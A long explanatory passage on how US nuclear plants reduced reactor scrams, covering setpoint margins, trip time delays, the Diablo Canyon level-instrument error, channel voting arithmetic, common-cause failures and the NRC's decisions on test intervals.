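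A runback has to start early enough to prevent a scram. At Brunswick Unit 1 in North Carolina in 2010, dampers fitted to the flow-sensing lines in 1977 delayed the signal to start one. The water level dropped to the trip limit before the runback could start, and the reactor scrammed. Quinn and colleagues list this event among spurious trips of the protection system, but the water level really had fallen. The scram was avoidable, and it was caused by a fault that had gone unnoticed for more than 30 years.

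### What remained to be fixed

Feedwater and turbine controls were still the leading causes of unplanned outages in 2012, according to Thomas and colleagues. They worked for Westinghouse, which sells control systems, but the review by Quinn and colleagues for Idaho National Laboratory also shows that feedwater still caused a lot of trouble. The table lists the six leading sources among the 96 potentially preventable scrams from January 2007 to July 2012. A few scrams count under more than one heading.

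| Source | Scrams | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater controls | 26 | Electronic failure (22) |
| Reactor protection system | 16 | Electronic failure (7) |
| Turbines that drive feedwater pumps | 11 | Electronic failure (4) |
| Feedwater control valves | 10 | Air supply failure (8) |
| Condensate system | 7 | Electronic failure and faulty procedure (2 each) |
| Feedwater pumps | 7 | Pump failure (3) |

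Some plants had installed redundant feedwater controls by 2012, but many had not. Still, no single improvement would have greatly reduced the total number of scrams. If redundant controllers had prevented all 22 electronic failures in feedwater controls, and better valve equipment had prevented all eight air failures, the industry would have avoided 30 of its 383 scrams, or about 8 percent.

Quinn and colleagues also considered what happens when a plant suddenly loses its connection to the grid. Ideally, the reactor would drop to low power and supply only the plant's own equipment until it could reconnect. To do this, the plant has to reduce reactor power quickly, send the excess steam elsewhere and keep the coolant pressure below the trip limit. Only certain US plants could do this after losing their full load. Others would have needed changes such as larger steam dump valves or faster control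 rods, along with new safety analyses and NRC approval.

Scrams have become less frequent since that review. The 383 scrams it covered average about 70 a year, or 0.67 per reactor per year. NukeWorker's average for 2021–2025 works out at 0.44 per reactor per year, about a third lower. These counts do not show which improvements caused the decline.

### How much of the decline came from removing faults?

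The strongest evidence comes from 76 established reactors that Stetson and colleagues followed. Balance-of-plant scrams at these reactors fell from 4.4 per critical year in 1984 to 2.3 in 1988. The group was fixed, so new reactors joining the fleet could not affect the rate.

*Operating Experience Feedback Report*, Bell and O'Reilly's 1989 review of progress in scram reduction for the NRC, recorded a similar decline. Stetson and colleagues used its figures to estimate balance-of-plant scrams, assuming that these made up two-thirds of the total every year, and got a fall from 4.9 to 2.3. The estimate supports the overall trend, but because it assumes a fixed share, it can't show whether balance-of-plant scrams fell faster than others.

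Between 1984 and 1988, component failures that led to balance-of-plant scrams at the 76 plants fell from 138 to 82, and human-related causes fell from 76 to 37. Together, these two declines account for two-thirds of the drop in all recorded causes. Stetson and colleagues could not identify any single factor as the main reason for the improvement, which is consistent with many small faults having caused these scrams.

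It is harder to tell how much the organized programs contributed. The number of recorded causes at the 76 plants rose between 1984 and 1985, then fell every year after the NUMARC initiative began, which is consistent with the programs having helped. However, automatic scrams had been falling since 1980, according to INPO's figures, so the programs may have sped up an existing trend.

Stetson and colleagues thought that owners' groups with aggressive programs were getting results. Among established reactors, balance-of-plant scrams at Westinghouse plants fell by nearly half, from 3.4 per reactor in 1984 to 1.8 in 1988. At Combustion Engineering plants, they rose from 2.3 to 3.3 between 1984 and 1987, then dropped to 1.3 in 1988, the lowest rate of any make. Because the rates could swing this much, we can learn little about whose program worked best by comparing manufacturers.

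Plants may also have improved because they were getting older. Stetson and colleagues compared established plants of different ages and found that plants had about 0.5 fewer balance-of-plant scrams over the five-year study for each additional year of age, or 0.1 fewer a year. At that rate, four years of aging would have removed about 0.4 scrams per reactor per year. The actual fall was about 1.2, so aging could explain roughly a third of it. This is a rough estimate, because the data were widely scattered and older plants also differed in design.

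Some of the improvement at an older plant comes from staff finding and repairing its early faults, and from operators learning how it behaves. That is still fault removal, even if no industry program prompted it, so plant aging is only partly a separate explanation for the decline in scrams.

Plants may also have reduced scrams by changing the protection system. In 1985 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, was studying ways to relax or remove some trip limits. *Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant* predicted that this would eliminate a significant fraction of scrams. Such changes were probably not the main cause of the decline in the 1980s. Between 1987 and 1988, scrams from feedwater faults fell by 35 percent and scrams from turbine faults by 32 percent. Relaxing the limits on steam generator water level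 could have reduced the feedwater scrams but would have done little to reduce the turbine scrams.

A rough calculation for the whole period since 1983 gives a similar answer. Scrams fell by about 6.1 per reactor per year. The outlying plants of 1983 account for about 1.1 of that, and spurious scrams for at most another 1.3. The remaining 3.7, about 60 percent of the decline, must have come mainly from fewer disturbances at established plants or from protection systems that now tolerate more of them. More careful testing also prevented some of the spurious scrams without changing the protection system. Fault removal therefore probably explains more than half of the decline, unless changes to trip limits had a much larger effect after 1988 than they seem to have had before.

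## How were trip limits and delays changed, and what happened to the safety margin?

Plants could also reduce scrams by moving trip limits or delaying trips. Either change can prevent a scram when a reading briefly crosses a limit but the reactor is in no danger. Both also make the protection system slower to respond to a real fault, so engineers had to show that the reactor would still be protected despite the slower response.

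### How engineers choose a setpoint

Engineers start from a safety limit, such as a coolant pressure of 110 percent of the design value. They then calculate how accidents would unfold and find a trip value, called the analysis limit, that keeps the plant within the safety limit. Because instruments have errors, engineers put the actual setpoint on the safe side of the analysis limit. Normal operation lies farther to the safe side.

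The Callaway plant in Missouri trips its reactor when the water in a steam generator falls too low. The plant's accident calculations assume that the trip comes only when the level reaches 0 percent, the bottom of the measuring instrument's range. Union Electric's *Steam Generator Level Reactor Trip Modification* (1988), the owner's application to change this trip, lists a setpoint of 14.8 percent for normal conditions, which leaves 14.8 percentage points as an allowance for error.

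Two independent instrument errors are unlikely to be at their worst together, so engineers combine errors of up to 3 and 4 points as √(3² + 4²) = 5 points rather than 7. An error that always pushes the reading the same way, called a bias, has to count in full. When Westinghouse engineers combined errors statistically in a study filed with the NRC, they found significant margin left over in nearly every trip's allowance.

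Margin can also go unused because an allowance covers conditions that are not present, a limit calculated for full power also applies at low power, or other trips already cover the same accidents. Engineers test whether a margin protects anything by removing it in a calculation, assuming the worst instrument errors, and checking whether the plant stays within its safety limits. The calculation can include only the errors and accidents they know about.

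### A longer wait at low power

The Westinghouse owners focused on the "low-low" level trip, which acts when a steam generator has lost so much water that it may soon stop taking heat from the reactor. The same signal starts auxiliary feedwater. At low power, shrink and swell can push the level down to this limit even when the generator holds enough water. A reactor at one-fifth of full power also boils water away only about one-fifth as fast, which leaves more time to add water.

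The owners therefore proposed a trip time delay. When the level reaches the limit, a timer starts. If the level recovers before the timer runs out, the reactor keeps running. Otherwise, the reactor trips and auxiliary feedwater starts. The delay holds back the cooling water as well as the control rods, so too long a delay could leave the reactor short of cooling.

Westinghouse's *Process Protection System Eagle 21 Upgrade, NSLB, MSS and TTD Implementation* (1994) gives the calculations for Watts Bar, a plant in Tennessee with four steam generators. The table shows two cases at 20 percent power, with times in seconds after the feedwater stops.

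| Event | All four generators lose feedwater | One generator loses feedwater |
|---|---|---|
| Level reaches the trip limit | 175 | 164 |
| Delay ends and the trip signal goes out | 280 | 294 |
| Control rods begin to fall | 282 | 296 |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps start | 340 | 354 |

The trip delay is 105 seconds when all four steam generators are low on water and 130 seconds when only one is, because the other three can still remove heat. There is no delay above 50 percent power, and below that the delay gets longer as power falls.

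The delay shortens if power rises while the timer is running, but it does not lengthen if power falls. If a second steam generator also runs low on water, the shorter delay for several generators applies. If that time has already passed, the reactor trips at once.

To set these delays, the engineers looked for the longest wait that still met the plant's safety criteria and made the accident no worse than the same accident at full power. For a loss of feedwater, auxiliary feedwater had to be able to remove the decay heat, and the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure, could not be allowed to fill with water. Before the change, the plant had more margin at low power than at full power, and the delay used up some of that excess.

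The engineers made several pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that the largest auxiliary feedwater pump, driven by steam, had failed and that true power was 9 points higher than the instruments showed. They also started the timer at a level of 0 percent, although the planned setpoint was 17 percent.

The first set of delays was acceptable for a loss of feedwater, but when the engineers calculated the effects of a broken feedwater pipe, they found the delays for several generators too long and had to shorten them. In the worst pipe break they calculated after this change, at 10 percent power, the trip signal came more than three minutes after the level reached the limit. Auxiliary feedwater did not remove decay heat as fast as the core produced it until about 75 minutes after the break, and in the meantime the pressurizer released water through its valves. The criteria allow this in such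 a rare accident as long as the core stays covered.

The delay also had to work alongside the plant's backup for a failure to scram, a separate system that shuts down the turbine and starts auxiliary feedwater. At Watts Bar, this backup is active above 40 percent power and acts after 30 seconds. Between 40 and 50 percent power, where the two systems overlap, the trip delay for several steam generators is shorter than 30 seconds, so the main protection system still acts first.

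Callaway chose a simpler version with only two delays. Leach, Gongaware and colleagues (1988), in *Implementation of the Steam Generator Low Low Level Reactor Trip Time Delay*, calculated that the plant could wait 240 seconds before tripping the reactor at up to 10 percent power and 130 seconds between 10 and 20 percent, however many steam generators had low water levels. They assumed the reactor had just come down from full power and so was producing more decay heat than one that had been at low power for days. The plant planned to set its timers eight seconds shorter, at 232 and 122 seconds, to allow for errors.

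The delay could prevent some of the feedwater trips that were common at low power, but it could not prevent trips at high power.

### What the NRC asked

The owners submitted the design in December 1986, and NRC reviewers sent questions the following March. *Steam Generator Low Water Level Protection System Modifications to Reduce Feedwater-Related Trips* (Miranda, LaMuro and McHugh, 1987) contains the owners' answers.

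The reviewers noticed that at 50 percent power a small pipe break seemed to have worse effects than one four times as large. They asked the owners to analyze the small break at 10 percent power too, where the delays were longer. The owners did so and reported that it met the criteria.

The reviewers also asked whether the delay would cause the pressurizer's safety valves to open in accidents that would otherwise have left them shut. Miranda and colleagues replied that it would not. In an ordinary loss of feedwater, relief valves on the steam generators could release about a quarter of the normal steam flow, and the original calculations had not counted this cooling. The public version of the answers omits some of the supporting results as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot fully check the reply.

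Another question concerned reactors whose power can rise as the coolant warms. Warmer coolant usually slows the chain reaction, but in some cores it speeds the reaction up slightly at low power or early in the life of the fuel. Such a reactor might therefore produce more and more heat during a trip delay. The owners answered that each plant would base its calculation on the highest power at which a given delay applied, plus an allowance for measurement error.

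The NRC approved the concept in January 1988, but each plant still had to justify its own version. Each plant had to submit logic diagrams, revised limits, an account of its measurement errors, and any changes to operating procedures and control-room displays. Union Electric replied that Callaway's normal operating procedures needed no change for the delay, because operators would take the same steps with more time.

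### An error allowance for accidents only

The owners found more unused margin in the allowance for instrument error. The instruments that measure the water level in the steam generator are inside the containment, the building around the reactor. They compare the pressure of that water with the pressure of a column of water in a thin tube, called the reference leg. If a pipe breaks and steam heats the building, the water in the tube becomes less dense and the instruments read too high. The heat also causes errors in the instruments themselves.

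Plants had been allowing for these errors at all times, although the errors arise only in an accident. The owners proposed an "environmental allowance modifier," a switch that selects a higher setpoint when pressure in the containment rises. At Callaway, the setpoint was 20.2 percent in accident conditions and 14.8 percent otherwise. In normal operation, the water level could therefore fall 5.4 percentage points further before causing a trip.

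The switch has to act before the instruments become too hot. It responds to pressure because pressure is easy to measure and evens out through the building faster than temperature does. A small leak is the hardest case because it raises the pressure slowly and only a little while the heat builds up. Callaway's feedwater system could replace up to 225 pounds of lost water a second, so leaks below that rate did not need a trip.

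Union Electric analyzed a leak of 140 pounds a second, using one calculation that minimized the pressure and another that maximized the temperature. The pressure peaked at 3.8 pounds per square inch above normal after about 410 seconds, when the surface of the level instrument was at about 175°F. The plant set the switch to act at 1.5 pounds per square inch. It based the instrument's error allowance on 230°F, well above the temperature by which the switch would have acted.

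The setpoint for normal conditions still includes some allowance for heat, because the reference leg warms up before the switch acts. Once the higher setpoint takes effect, it remains until the pressure has fallen and someone resets it by hand. If a pressure channel fails, operators can put it in the tripped state, which selects the higher setpoint.

With this change, the plant still has the full allowance in an accident, provided the switch works. The level trip now also depends on the instruments that measure containment pressure.

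### Could some trips go altogether?

The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, part of the Electric Power Research Institute, considered larger changes. Chao, Layman and Vine (1987), in *Reducing Scram Frequency by Modifying Reactor Setpoints for a Westinghouse Four-Loop Plant*, calculated that a plant could do without the trip on low-low steam generator water level at or below 50 percent power. If the steam generators stopped removing heat, the reactor would still scram on high pressure or high water level in the pressurizer, before the pressurizer's safety valves opened. The scram would then be triggered by the effects of lost cooling rather than by the falling water level that caused them.

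Chao and colleagues also examined the reactor trip that follows a turbine shutdown. Plants applied this trip above 10 percent power, and the study found that plants could raise the threshold to 50 percent as long as the condenser was available to take the unused steam. A turbine shutdown at 40 percent power would then no longer cause a scram.

Engineers reached similar conclusions for other plants:

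- Yu, Pei and Ma (1989), in *Reducing Scram Frequency by Relaxing Reactor Trip Setpoints at Maanshan*, studied a Westinghouse plant in Taiwan. They found that it could lower the low-low level setpoint from 17 to 5 percent when running below half power, and raise the turbine-trip threshold from 10 to 30 percent.
- *Safety analyses using RETRAN-02 with relaxed trip setpoints on Combustion Engineering reactors* reports acceptable results after relaxing three trips: the Combustion Engineering analyses covered low steam generator level, turbine shutdown, and a trip that responds to falling coolant pressure and shrinking thermal margin.
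- The B&W Owners Group sent the NRC reports in 1985 that supported a higher setpoint for the high-pressure trip and a higher threshold for the turbine trip. Utilities could cite these reports when they applied to change their own plants.

The strength of these findings depends on their assumptions. Yu and colleagues used a best-estimate calculation, which aims for the most realistic outcome rather than a deliberately pessimistic one. They checked whether the pressurizer's relief valves would stay shut. This is a demanding test because a relief valve that sticks open lets coolant escape, as happened at Three Mile Island.

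Chao and colleagues also concluded that plants could remove a trip triggered by low water level together with too little feedwater flow. They noted that the safety analysis had never included this trip. But the trip had a purpose, which Westinghouse explains in its account of how Watts Bar removed it.

At Watts Bar, some level sensors served both the feedwater controls and the protection system. A sensor that failed high could make the controls cut the feedwater and also prevent one of three protection channels from detecting the falling level. If a second channel then failed, only one would be left, but the low-low trip needed two. The feedwater-flow trip covered this combination of failures.

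Watts Bar therefore installed a device that sends the middle of the three level readings to the feedwater controls. A single faulty sensor can no longer cause the controls to cut the flow, so the plant no longer needs the extra trip to guard against that failure. A trip that is not used in the accident calculations can still protect against a failure that those calculations don't include.

### What the safety test could miss

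Union Electric had to show that its changes would not make a known accident or equipment malfunction more likely or more serious, create a new kind of accident or malfunction, or reduce the margins defined in the plant's operating license. It used calculations to show this. The engineers rechecked the four of the plant's standard accident analyses that relied on the low-low level trip. Leach and colleagues listed about two dozen others as unaffected because they did not rely on it.

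Such calculations are valid only if the plant matches their assumptions. For Watts Bar, Westinghouse had assumed insulation on the reference legs, but the owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, decided not to install any. Without it, a pipe break inside the containment could have distorted the level readings so much that the low-low trip would not have acted at its planned setpoint. Correcting for this would have raised the setpoint from 17 percent to about 24 to 27 percent. The owner instead calculated that high containment pressure would trip the reactor earlier, and took responsibility for that part of the analysis.

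Engineers at Diablo Canyon in California did not discover an error in a trip setpoint until the plant was running. In 1989 the plant lowered its low-low level setpoint, the steam generator water level that triggers an automatic trip, from 15 to 7.2 percent, based on a Westinghouse calculation. On February 9, 2002, a valve failed closed and cut off the feedwater to one of Unit 2's steam generators at full power. According to the NRC (2002), the water fell below the setpoint, but the instrument reading leveled out at 7.5 percent, so the reactor did not trip automatically. Operators scrammed it by hand about a minute after the valve closed.

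The error came from a plate inside the steam generator. Steam flowing through holes in the plate created a pressure difference between the level instruments' two connection points, so the instruments showed more water than was there. At Callaway, the instrument's whole range covers only about 3.2 pounds per square inch (psi), so a pressure difference of 0.22 psi shifts the reading by 6.8 percentage points.

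Diablo Canyon's staff did not realize at first that an automatic trip should have occurred. They trusted the faulty readings over another instrument that showed a much lower level, and they restarted the reactor the next day. Five days after the scram, Westinghouse told them about the error. They reduced power on both units and then restored the old setpoint of 15 percent. NRC inspectors called the problem risk-significant but rated the failure to catch it green, the agency's lowest level of significance.

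The 1989 change removed 7.8 points of margin that appeared unused but would have covered an error nobody had recognized. The NRC does not say that the plant made the change to reduce scrams, but the scram-reduction programs proposed the same kind of change.

Engineers had some of the evidence before 1989. *Revision to SG Water Level Low-Low LCO Applicability and Allowable Values* (2002), an application from Callaway's owner, by then renamed AmerenUE, traces the 0.22-pound figure to tests at Wolf Creek in 1986 and 1987. Westinghouse recognized the problem only in 1998, while using newer computer models to design replacement steam generators.

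Callaway had the same error and raised both of its setpoints by 6.8 points.

| Callaway's low-low level trip | Normal conditions | Accident conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Level assumed in the accident calculations | 0% | 0% |
| Setpoint in the 1988 application | 14.8% | 20.2% |
| Setpoint after the 2002 correction | 21.6% | 27.0% |

Callaway's setpoint for normal conditions is now higher than its setpoint for accident conditions used to be. The plant kept the difference between the two setpoints, but the correction removed more operating margin than the conditional allowance had added.

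AmerenUE found that Callaway's old setpoints still had enough margin for a simple loss of feedwater, because the containment would stay cool and the plant would not need its allowance for heat. They did not have enough for a pipe break inside the containment, but the company expected other trips, such as the one for high coolant pressure, to shut down the reactor before the core was damaged.

Salem in New Jersey and Sequoyah in Tennessee had also left out the error. Sequoyah used its environmental allowance switch to keep the higher setpoint in force continuously until it could recalibrate the instruments.

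The 2002 reports identify no fault in the trip time delay. The plate causes a smaller error when less steam is flowing, and at Callaway the existing margin covered the error below 27 percent power. The delay applied only up to about 22 percent power.

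## How can voting and testing cut false trips, and what do they cost in reliability?

A plant can reduce false trips without changing its trip limits by requiring more channels to agree before the reactor trips, or by changing how and how often technicians test the channels. Either change also affects the chance that the system fails to trip the reactor when it should.

### The arithmetic of voting

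Let p be the chance that a channel signals a trip falsely, and q the chance that it fails to signal one when needed. Assume for now that the channels fail independently.

In a two-channel system, each channel has a probability p of giving a false trip signal and a probability q of failing to signal when a trip is needed. If the channels are independent and either one can trip the reactor (one-out-of-two voting), the probability of a false trip is 2p − p² and the probability of missing a real trip is q². Requiring both channels to signal (two-out-of-two voting) lowers the probability of a false trip to p² but raises the probability of missing a real one to 2q − q².

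With two-out-of-three voting, a false trip needs at least two false signals. Any of three pairs of channels can supply them while the remaining channel stays quiet, or all three channels can signal at once:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The system fails to trip if at least two of the three channels fail, so the same formula applies with q in place of p.

With two-out-of-four voting, the reactor avoids a false trip if no channel signals falsely or only one does. The chance of a false trip is therefore

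1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³ = 6p² − 8p³ + 3p⁴.

The system fails to trip only if at least three of the four channels fail:

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴ = 4q³ − 3q⁴.

The table uses p = 0.05 and q = 0.01. Real channels usually have lower values, but high values make the differences easier to see.

| Voting logic | Chance of a false trip | Failures to trip per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 5% | 10,000 |
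| One out of two | 9.75% | 100 |
| Two out of two | 0.25% | 19,900 |
| Two out of three | 0.73% | 298 |
| Two out of four | 1.40% | 4 |

With two channels, a plant can reduce either false trips or failures to trip, but only by making the other more likely than with a single channel. With three channels, it can reduce both. Adding a fourth nearly doubles false trips compared with two-out-of-three voting, but makes a failure to trip 75 times less likely.

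*Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), an analysis of Westinghouse protection systems for the NRC, lists the voting rules for trips at a typical plant with four steam generators. Most trips that matter at power need two out of four or two out of three signals. The trip on high neutron levels during startup needs only one out of two. A false trip at that stage loses little output, which may be why designers accepted a rule that causes more of them. The trip that follows a turbine shutdown needs either two of three low oil-pressure signals or signals from all four turbine stop valves. A single faulty valve switch could block the four-out-of-four vote, but the oil-pressure signals would still trip the reactor.

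### When channels fail together

The figure of 4 failures per million depends on the assumption that channels fail independently. In practice, a design error, a wrong calibration or a bad batch of parts can disable all of them at once. Suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from such a common cause. For two-out-of-four voting, the chance of a failure to trip is then roughly

βq + 4q³.

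When q = 0.01 and β = 0.0004, only one channel failure in 2,500 is shared, yet common causes account for half of all failures to trip.

If 5 percent of channel failures have a common cause, the two-out-of-four system fails about 503 times per million demands instead of 4, and common causes account for more than 99 percent of those failures. The two-out-of-three system fails about 769 times per million. Adding a fourth channel therefore prevents only about a third of the failures, though it would make the system 75 times more reliable if all failures were independent, and adding a fifth channel would prevent almost none of the remaining failures.

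The 5 percent is an illustration, but analyses of real systems show the same pattern. Eide and colleagues estimated that a common Westinghouse design would fail to trip automatically about 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, with about 95 percent of that due to common-cause failures. Nearly half of the total came from the two circuit cards that hold the trip breakers closed. These cards are downstream of the channels, so better voting among the channels cannot compensate if both cards fail.

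The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1989) compares the manufacturers' estimates with the agency's own, which sometimes differ greatly. For one Babcock and Wilcox design, the owners calculated that the system would fail once in 10 billion demands. The NRC's figure was 3 in 100,000, which included common-cause failures because it was based on experience with reactors worldwide. The analysts attributed such differences to scarce data and different modeling assumptions. They also found that multiplying the independent failure rates by ten barely changed the results for Combustion Engineering plants, because common-cause failures of the trip breakers made up most of the total.

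### Why testing causes trips

To test a channel, a technician usually feeds it an artificial signal and checks that it responds. During the test, the channel has to be either tripped or bypassed.

Tripping one of four channels turns two-out-of-four voting into one-out-of-three. Bypassing the channel takes it out of the vote, so two of the other three must trip to scram the reactor. The table shows how the error rates change, with the same p and q as before.

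| State of the system | Effective vote | Chance of a false trip | Failures per million, independent channels | Failures per million, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels in service | Two out of four | 1.4% | 4 | 503 |
| One channel tripped | One out of three | 14.3% | 1 | 501 |
| One channel bypassed | Two out of three | 0.7% | 298 | 769 |

Tripping the channel makes a false trip about ten times as likely. The multiple is roughly 3p ÷ 6p², or 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a single channel trips falsely. It is therefore larger for more dependable channels, reaching 50 when p is 0.01. Bypassing the channel makes a false trip less likely than in normal operation but a failure to trip more likely.

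How much a bypass reduces reliability also depends on how long it lasts. If technicians bypass each of the four channels for four hours every month, the system spends about 2 percent of its time with two-out-of-three voting, which adds about 6 failures per million demands on average. This would more than double the failure rate if the channels were independent, but would raise it by only about 1 percent if 5 percent of failures were shared.

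Bypassing a channel reduces reliability far more in a trip function with only three channels. Both remaining channels must then work to trip the reactor (two-out-of-two voting), and if the channels are independent, the failure rate rises from 298 to 19,900 per million for as long as the bypass lasts.

Plants did a lot of testing. Limerick in Pennsylvania performed 14,888 surveillance tests in 1986, more than 40 a day, according to the NRC. The agency lists protection system tests among those that most often caused scrams. Its *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993) followed a review of all the testing that plants' licenses required at power.

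TSTF's *RPS and ESFAS Test Times and Completion Times (WCAP-14333)* (2002) explains that most Westinghouse plants tested channels in the tripped state because they had no built-in way to bypass them. The Technical Specification Task Force (TSTF) is an industry group that drafts changes to the standard operating rules in plant licenses.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia had installed bypass equipment but had told the NRC it would use the equipment only for testing. On February 2, 1994, an instrument measuring coolant pressure at Unit 1 began to drift, and staff took it out of service for repair. Because this was maintenance, they put its channel in the tripped state instead of bypassing it. While workers were removing the instrument, someone bumped a valve and briefly vented the tube that served as its reference leg. A second instrument shared the same tube, so it registered a false low pressure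 and supplied the second vote. The reactor scrammed and the emergency cooling system started, although the coolant pressure was normal.

In *Use of Bypass Test Capability for Instrumentation Maintenance* (1994), a letter sent eight days later, the plant's owner, Georgia Power, asked the NRC to agree to bypasses during maintenance too. Staff could bypass a channel for up to six hours, then would have to trip it if they had not repaired it. Georgia Power argued that this would have prevented the scram. The voting arithmetic supports the claim, since the one false reading could not have caused a scram without a second. According to the letter, NRC staff had already agreed by telephone.

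The shared tube also shows that false signals can have a common cause. If someone had vented the tube while both instruments were in normal service, both would probably have read low, and the reactor would have tripped even with all four channels working.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

Technicians test channels to find hidden faults that would prevent a trip. If such faults occur at a steady rate λ and technicians test every T months, a fault can arise at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The chance that the channel is unable to trip at a given moment is therefore about

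q ≈ λT/2.

*Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics* (Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula. For example, a channel that develops one hidden fault every ten years on average is unavailable about 0.4 percent of the time with monthly tests and 1.25 percent with quarterly tests.

Tripling the test interval triples q, the probability that a channel will fail to trip when needed. In a two-out-of-four system whose channels fail independently, the probability that the whole system fails to trip is proportional to q³, so it rises by a factor of about 27. The probability of a common-cause failure rises only by a factor of three.

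Plants can find common-cause faults sooner, without adding tests, by staggering the tests of each channel. If technicians test all four channels on the same day each quarter, a fault shared by all four stays hidden for about six and a half weeks on average. If they instead test one channel about every three weeks, the average falls to about a week and a half. In 1985 the NRC allowed Westinghouse plants longer intervals between tests on the condition that they stagger them. It dropped the condition in 1989, partly because the channels contributed little to the system's overall chance of failure.

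More frequent testing has limits too. After breakers failed to open at the Salem plant in February 1983, the NRC told every plant, in Generic Letter 83-28, to check whether its test intervals were consistent with high reliability. Plants had to account for uncertain failure rates, common-cause failures, the loss of redundancy during a test, testers' mistakes, and wear from testing. In its 1989 evaluation, the NRC concluded that the existing intervals were adequate. Testing weekly instead of monthly would at best cut the failure probability by a little less than a factor of four, but it could stress the equipment and so cause common-cause failures. Some faults would also not show up in a test.

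There is therefore a best interval between too much testing and too little. Risk from hidden faults grows in proportion to the interval, and risk from test-induced scrams falls in proportion to it:

risk = aT + b/T.

Here a depends on how often disturbances require a scram and how quickly hidden faults develop, and b depends on how often a test causes a scram and how dangerous that scram is. The total is lowest at T = √(b/a), where the two parts are equal. Choi and Jiang, engineers at the University of Western Ontario, built a more detailed model of the same trade-off for a shutdown system in Canada's CANDU reactors. The model combines the core damage risk from spurious trips with the risk from unavailable channels.

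### Issue 112: monthly or quarterly tests?

The Westinghouse owners proposed to change this balance in a report called WCAP-10271, which they sent to the NRC in February 1983 and modified after the Salem failures. According to NRC's *Issue 112*, they wanted four changes:

- Technicians would test channels quarterly instead of monthly.
- Staff could leave a faulty channel untripped for six hours instead of one.
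- Staff could bypass a faulty channel for four hours instead of two while testing another channel for the same trip. The owners suggested leaving the faulty channel tripped in such cases and bypassing the one under test.
- Technicians would bypass channels for routine tests instead of tripping them.

The owners estimated these effects:

| Quantity | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Chance that the system fails to trip, per demand | up 4 in 10 million |
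| Core-melt frequency from failures to scram, per year | up 5 in 100 million |
| Core-melt frequency from needless trips, per year | down 7 in 100 million |
| Net core-melt frequency, per year | down 2 in 100 million |

On these figures, the plant becomes slightly safer although its protection system becomes slightly less reliable. The NRC treated the difference as essentially no change in risk. The larger benefit was the labor saved. Testing the channels took 3,120 hours of work per reactor per year, and quarterly testing would save about two-thirds of that. At $100,000 per reactor per year, the industry would save about $160 million across 61 reactors with an average of 26 years remaining. The NRC had accepted the report, with limitations, in February 1985.

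The net gain in safety disappears if the added risk from failures to scram is 40 percent higher than estimated, or if the benefit from fewer trips is 29 percent lower. The uncertainty in estimates of protection system reliability is much larger than these margins. For the Westinghouse system, Eide and colleagues give a 90 percent range of 5.8 to 57 failures per million demands, about a factor of ten.

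The conclusion that the change in risk is small is much more robust. If the added risk from failures to scram were ten times the estimate, the net increase would be 43 in 100 million per year, less than 1 percent of the total core damage frequency in the plant model the owners used later.

As another check, the TSTF document reports that later model's estimates of how the WCAP-10271 changes, and a further set proposed in 1995 as WCAP-14333, affect core damage frequency. The model covers both the trip system and the instruments that start emergency equipment, so its figures are larger. The table gives the changes in core damage frequency per 10 million reactor-years, relative to about 570 under the original rules.

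| Changes in force | Two-out-of-four channels | Two-out-of-three channels |
|---|---|---|
| WCAP-10271, ignoring fewer trips | +9.4 | +12 |
| WCAP-10271, counting fewer trips | −5.5 | −3.4 |
| Both sets, ignoring fewer trips | +13 | +18 |
| Both sets, counting fewer trips | −2.3 | +2.4 |

As in Issue 112, the first set of changes lowers risk only if analysts count the avoided trips. With both sets in force, plants with three channels have slightly more risk than under the original rules, even when the avoided trips are counted. All of these differences in risk are about 3 percent of the total or less.

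Another analysis covered only the emergency-equipment instruments. Georgia Power attached the NRC's 1989 review of it to the Vogtle letter. The owners expected longer test intervals and outage times to raise core damage frequency by 2.4 percent, and the NRC's contractor, Brookhaven National Laboratory, calculated 2.8 percent. NRC staff set an upper bound of 6 percent and accepted it as small compared with the uncertainty in the calculations. They also required each plant to check that its setpoints allowed for the extra instrument drift that might build up between less frequent tests. A larger allowance for drift could bring back some of the false trips that less testing avoids.

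Issue 112's figures also allow a rough estimate of the best test interval, if we assume that the whole change in risk came from moving from monthly to quarterly tests. Let total risk be aT + b/T, where T is the interval in months and risk is in units of 1 in 100 million per year. Moving from monthly to quarterly tests adds 2a, which equals 5, and removes two-thirds of b, which equals 7, so a is 2.5 and b is 10.5. Total risk is lowest when the interval is √(10.5/2.5), or about two months. It is 13 with monthly tests, 11 with quarterly tests and nearly 17 with tests every six months. The estimate is crude because the bypass changes also contributed to the figures, but it suggests that a quarterly interval was already slightly too long for a reactor of the early 1980s.

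### Longer intervals after 1985

The owners nevertheless sought more time for repairs and testing in WCAP-14333, which the NRC approved in 1998. It kept the same test intervals but gave staff 72 hours instead of six to trip a faulty channel, and let them bypass a channel for testing for 12 hours instead of four. The owners argued that people rushing to finish work on instruments were more likely to cause a scram. Their calculation assumed that every repair would take the full time allowed, although most utilities in their survey did not expect repairs to take longer than before.

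WCAP-15376, which the NRC approved in December 2002, then lengthened the test intervals themselves. The table shows the changes for plants with Westinghouse's solid-state protection system, based on the TSTF document and NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station, Unit No. 1* (2017).

| Equipment | Original | After WCAP-10271 | After WCAP-15376 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
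| Logic trains | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Reactor trip breakers | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |

Each plant had to apply to use the new rules. Summer, in South Carolina, received approval only in 2017.

A channel fault that once stayed hidden for two weeks on average could now stay hidden for three months. Whether this made a plant riskier depends partly on how often the reactor needed to scram. The US scram rate fell about sevenfold between 1983 and 2000. If real disturbances fell by as much, a hidden fault had about one-seventh as many chances to interfere with a needed scram. The best test interval in the rough calculation above would then lengthen from two months to about five and a half, so a six-month interval would be close to the best choice. But if tests also became seven times less likely to cause a scram, the best interval would still be about two months.

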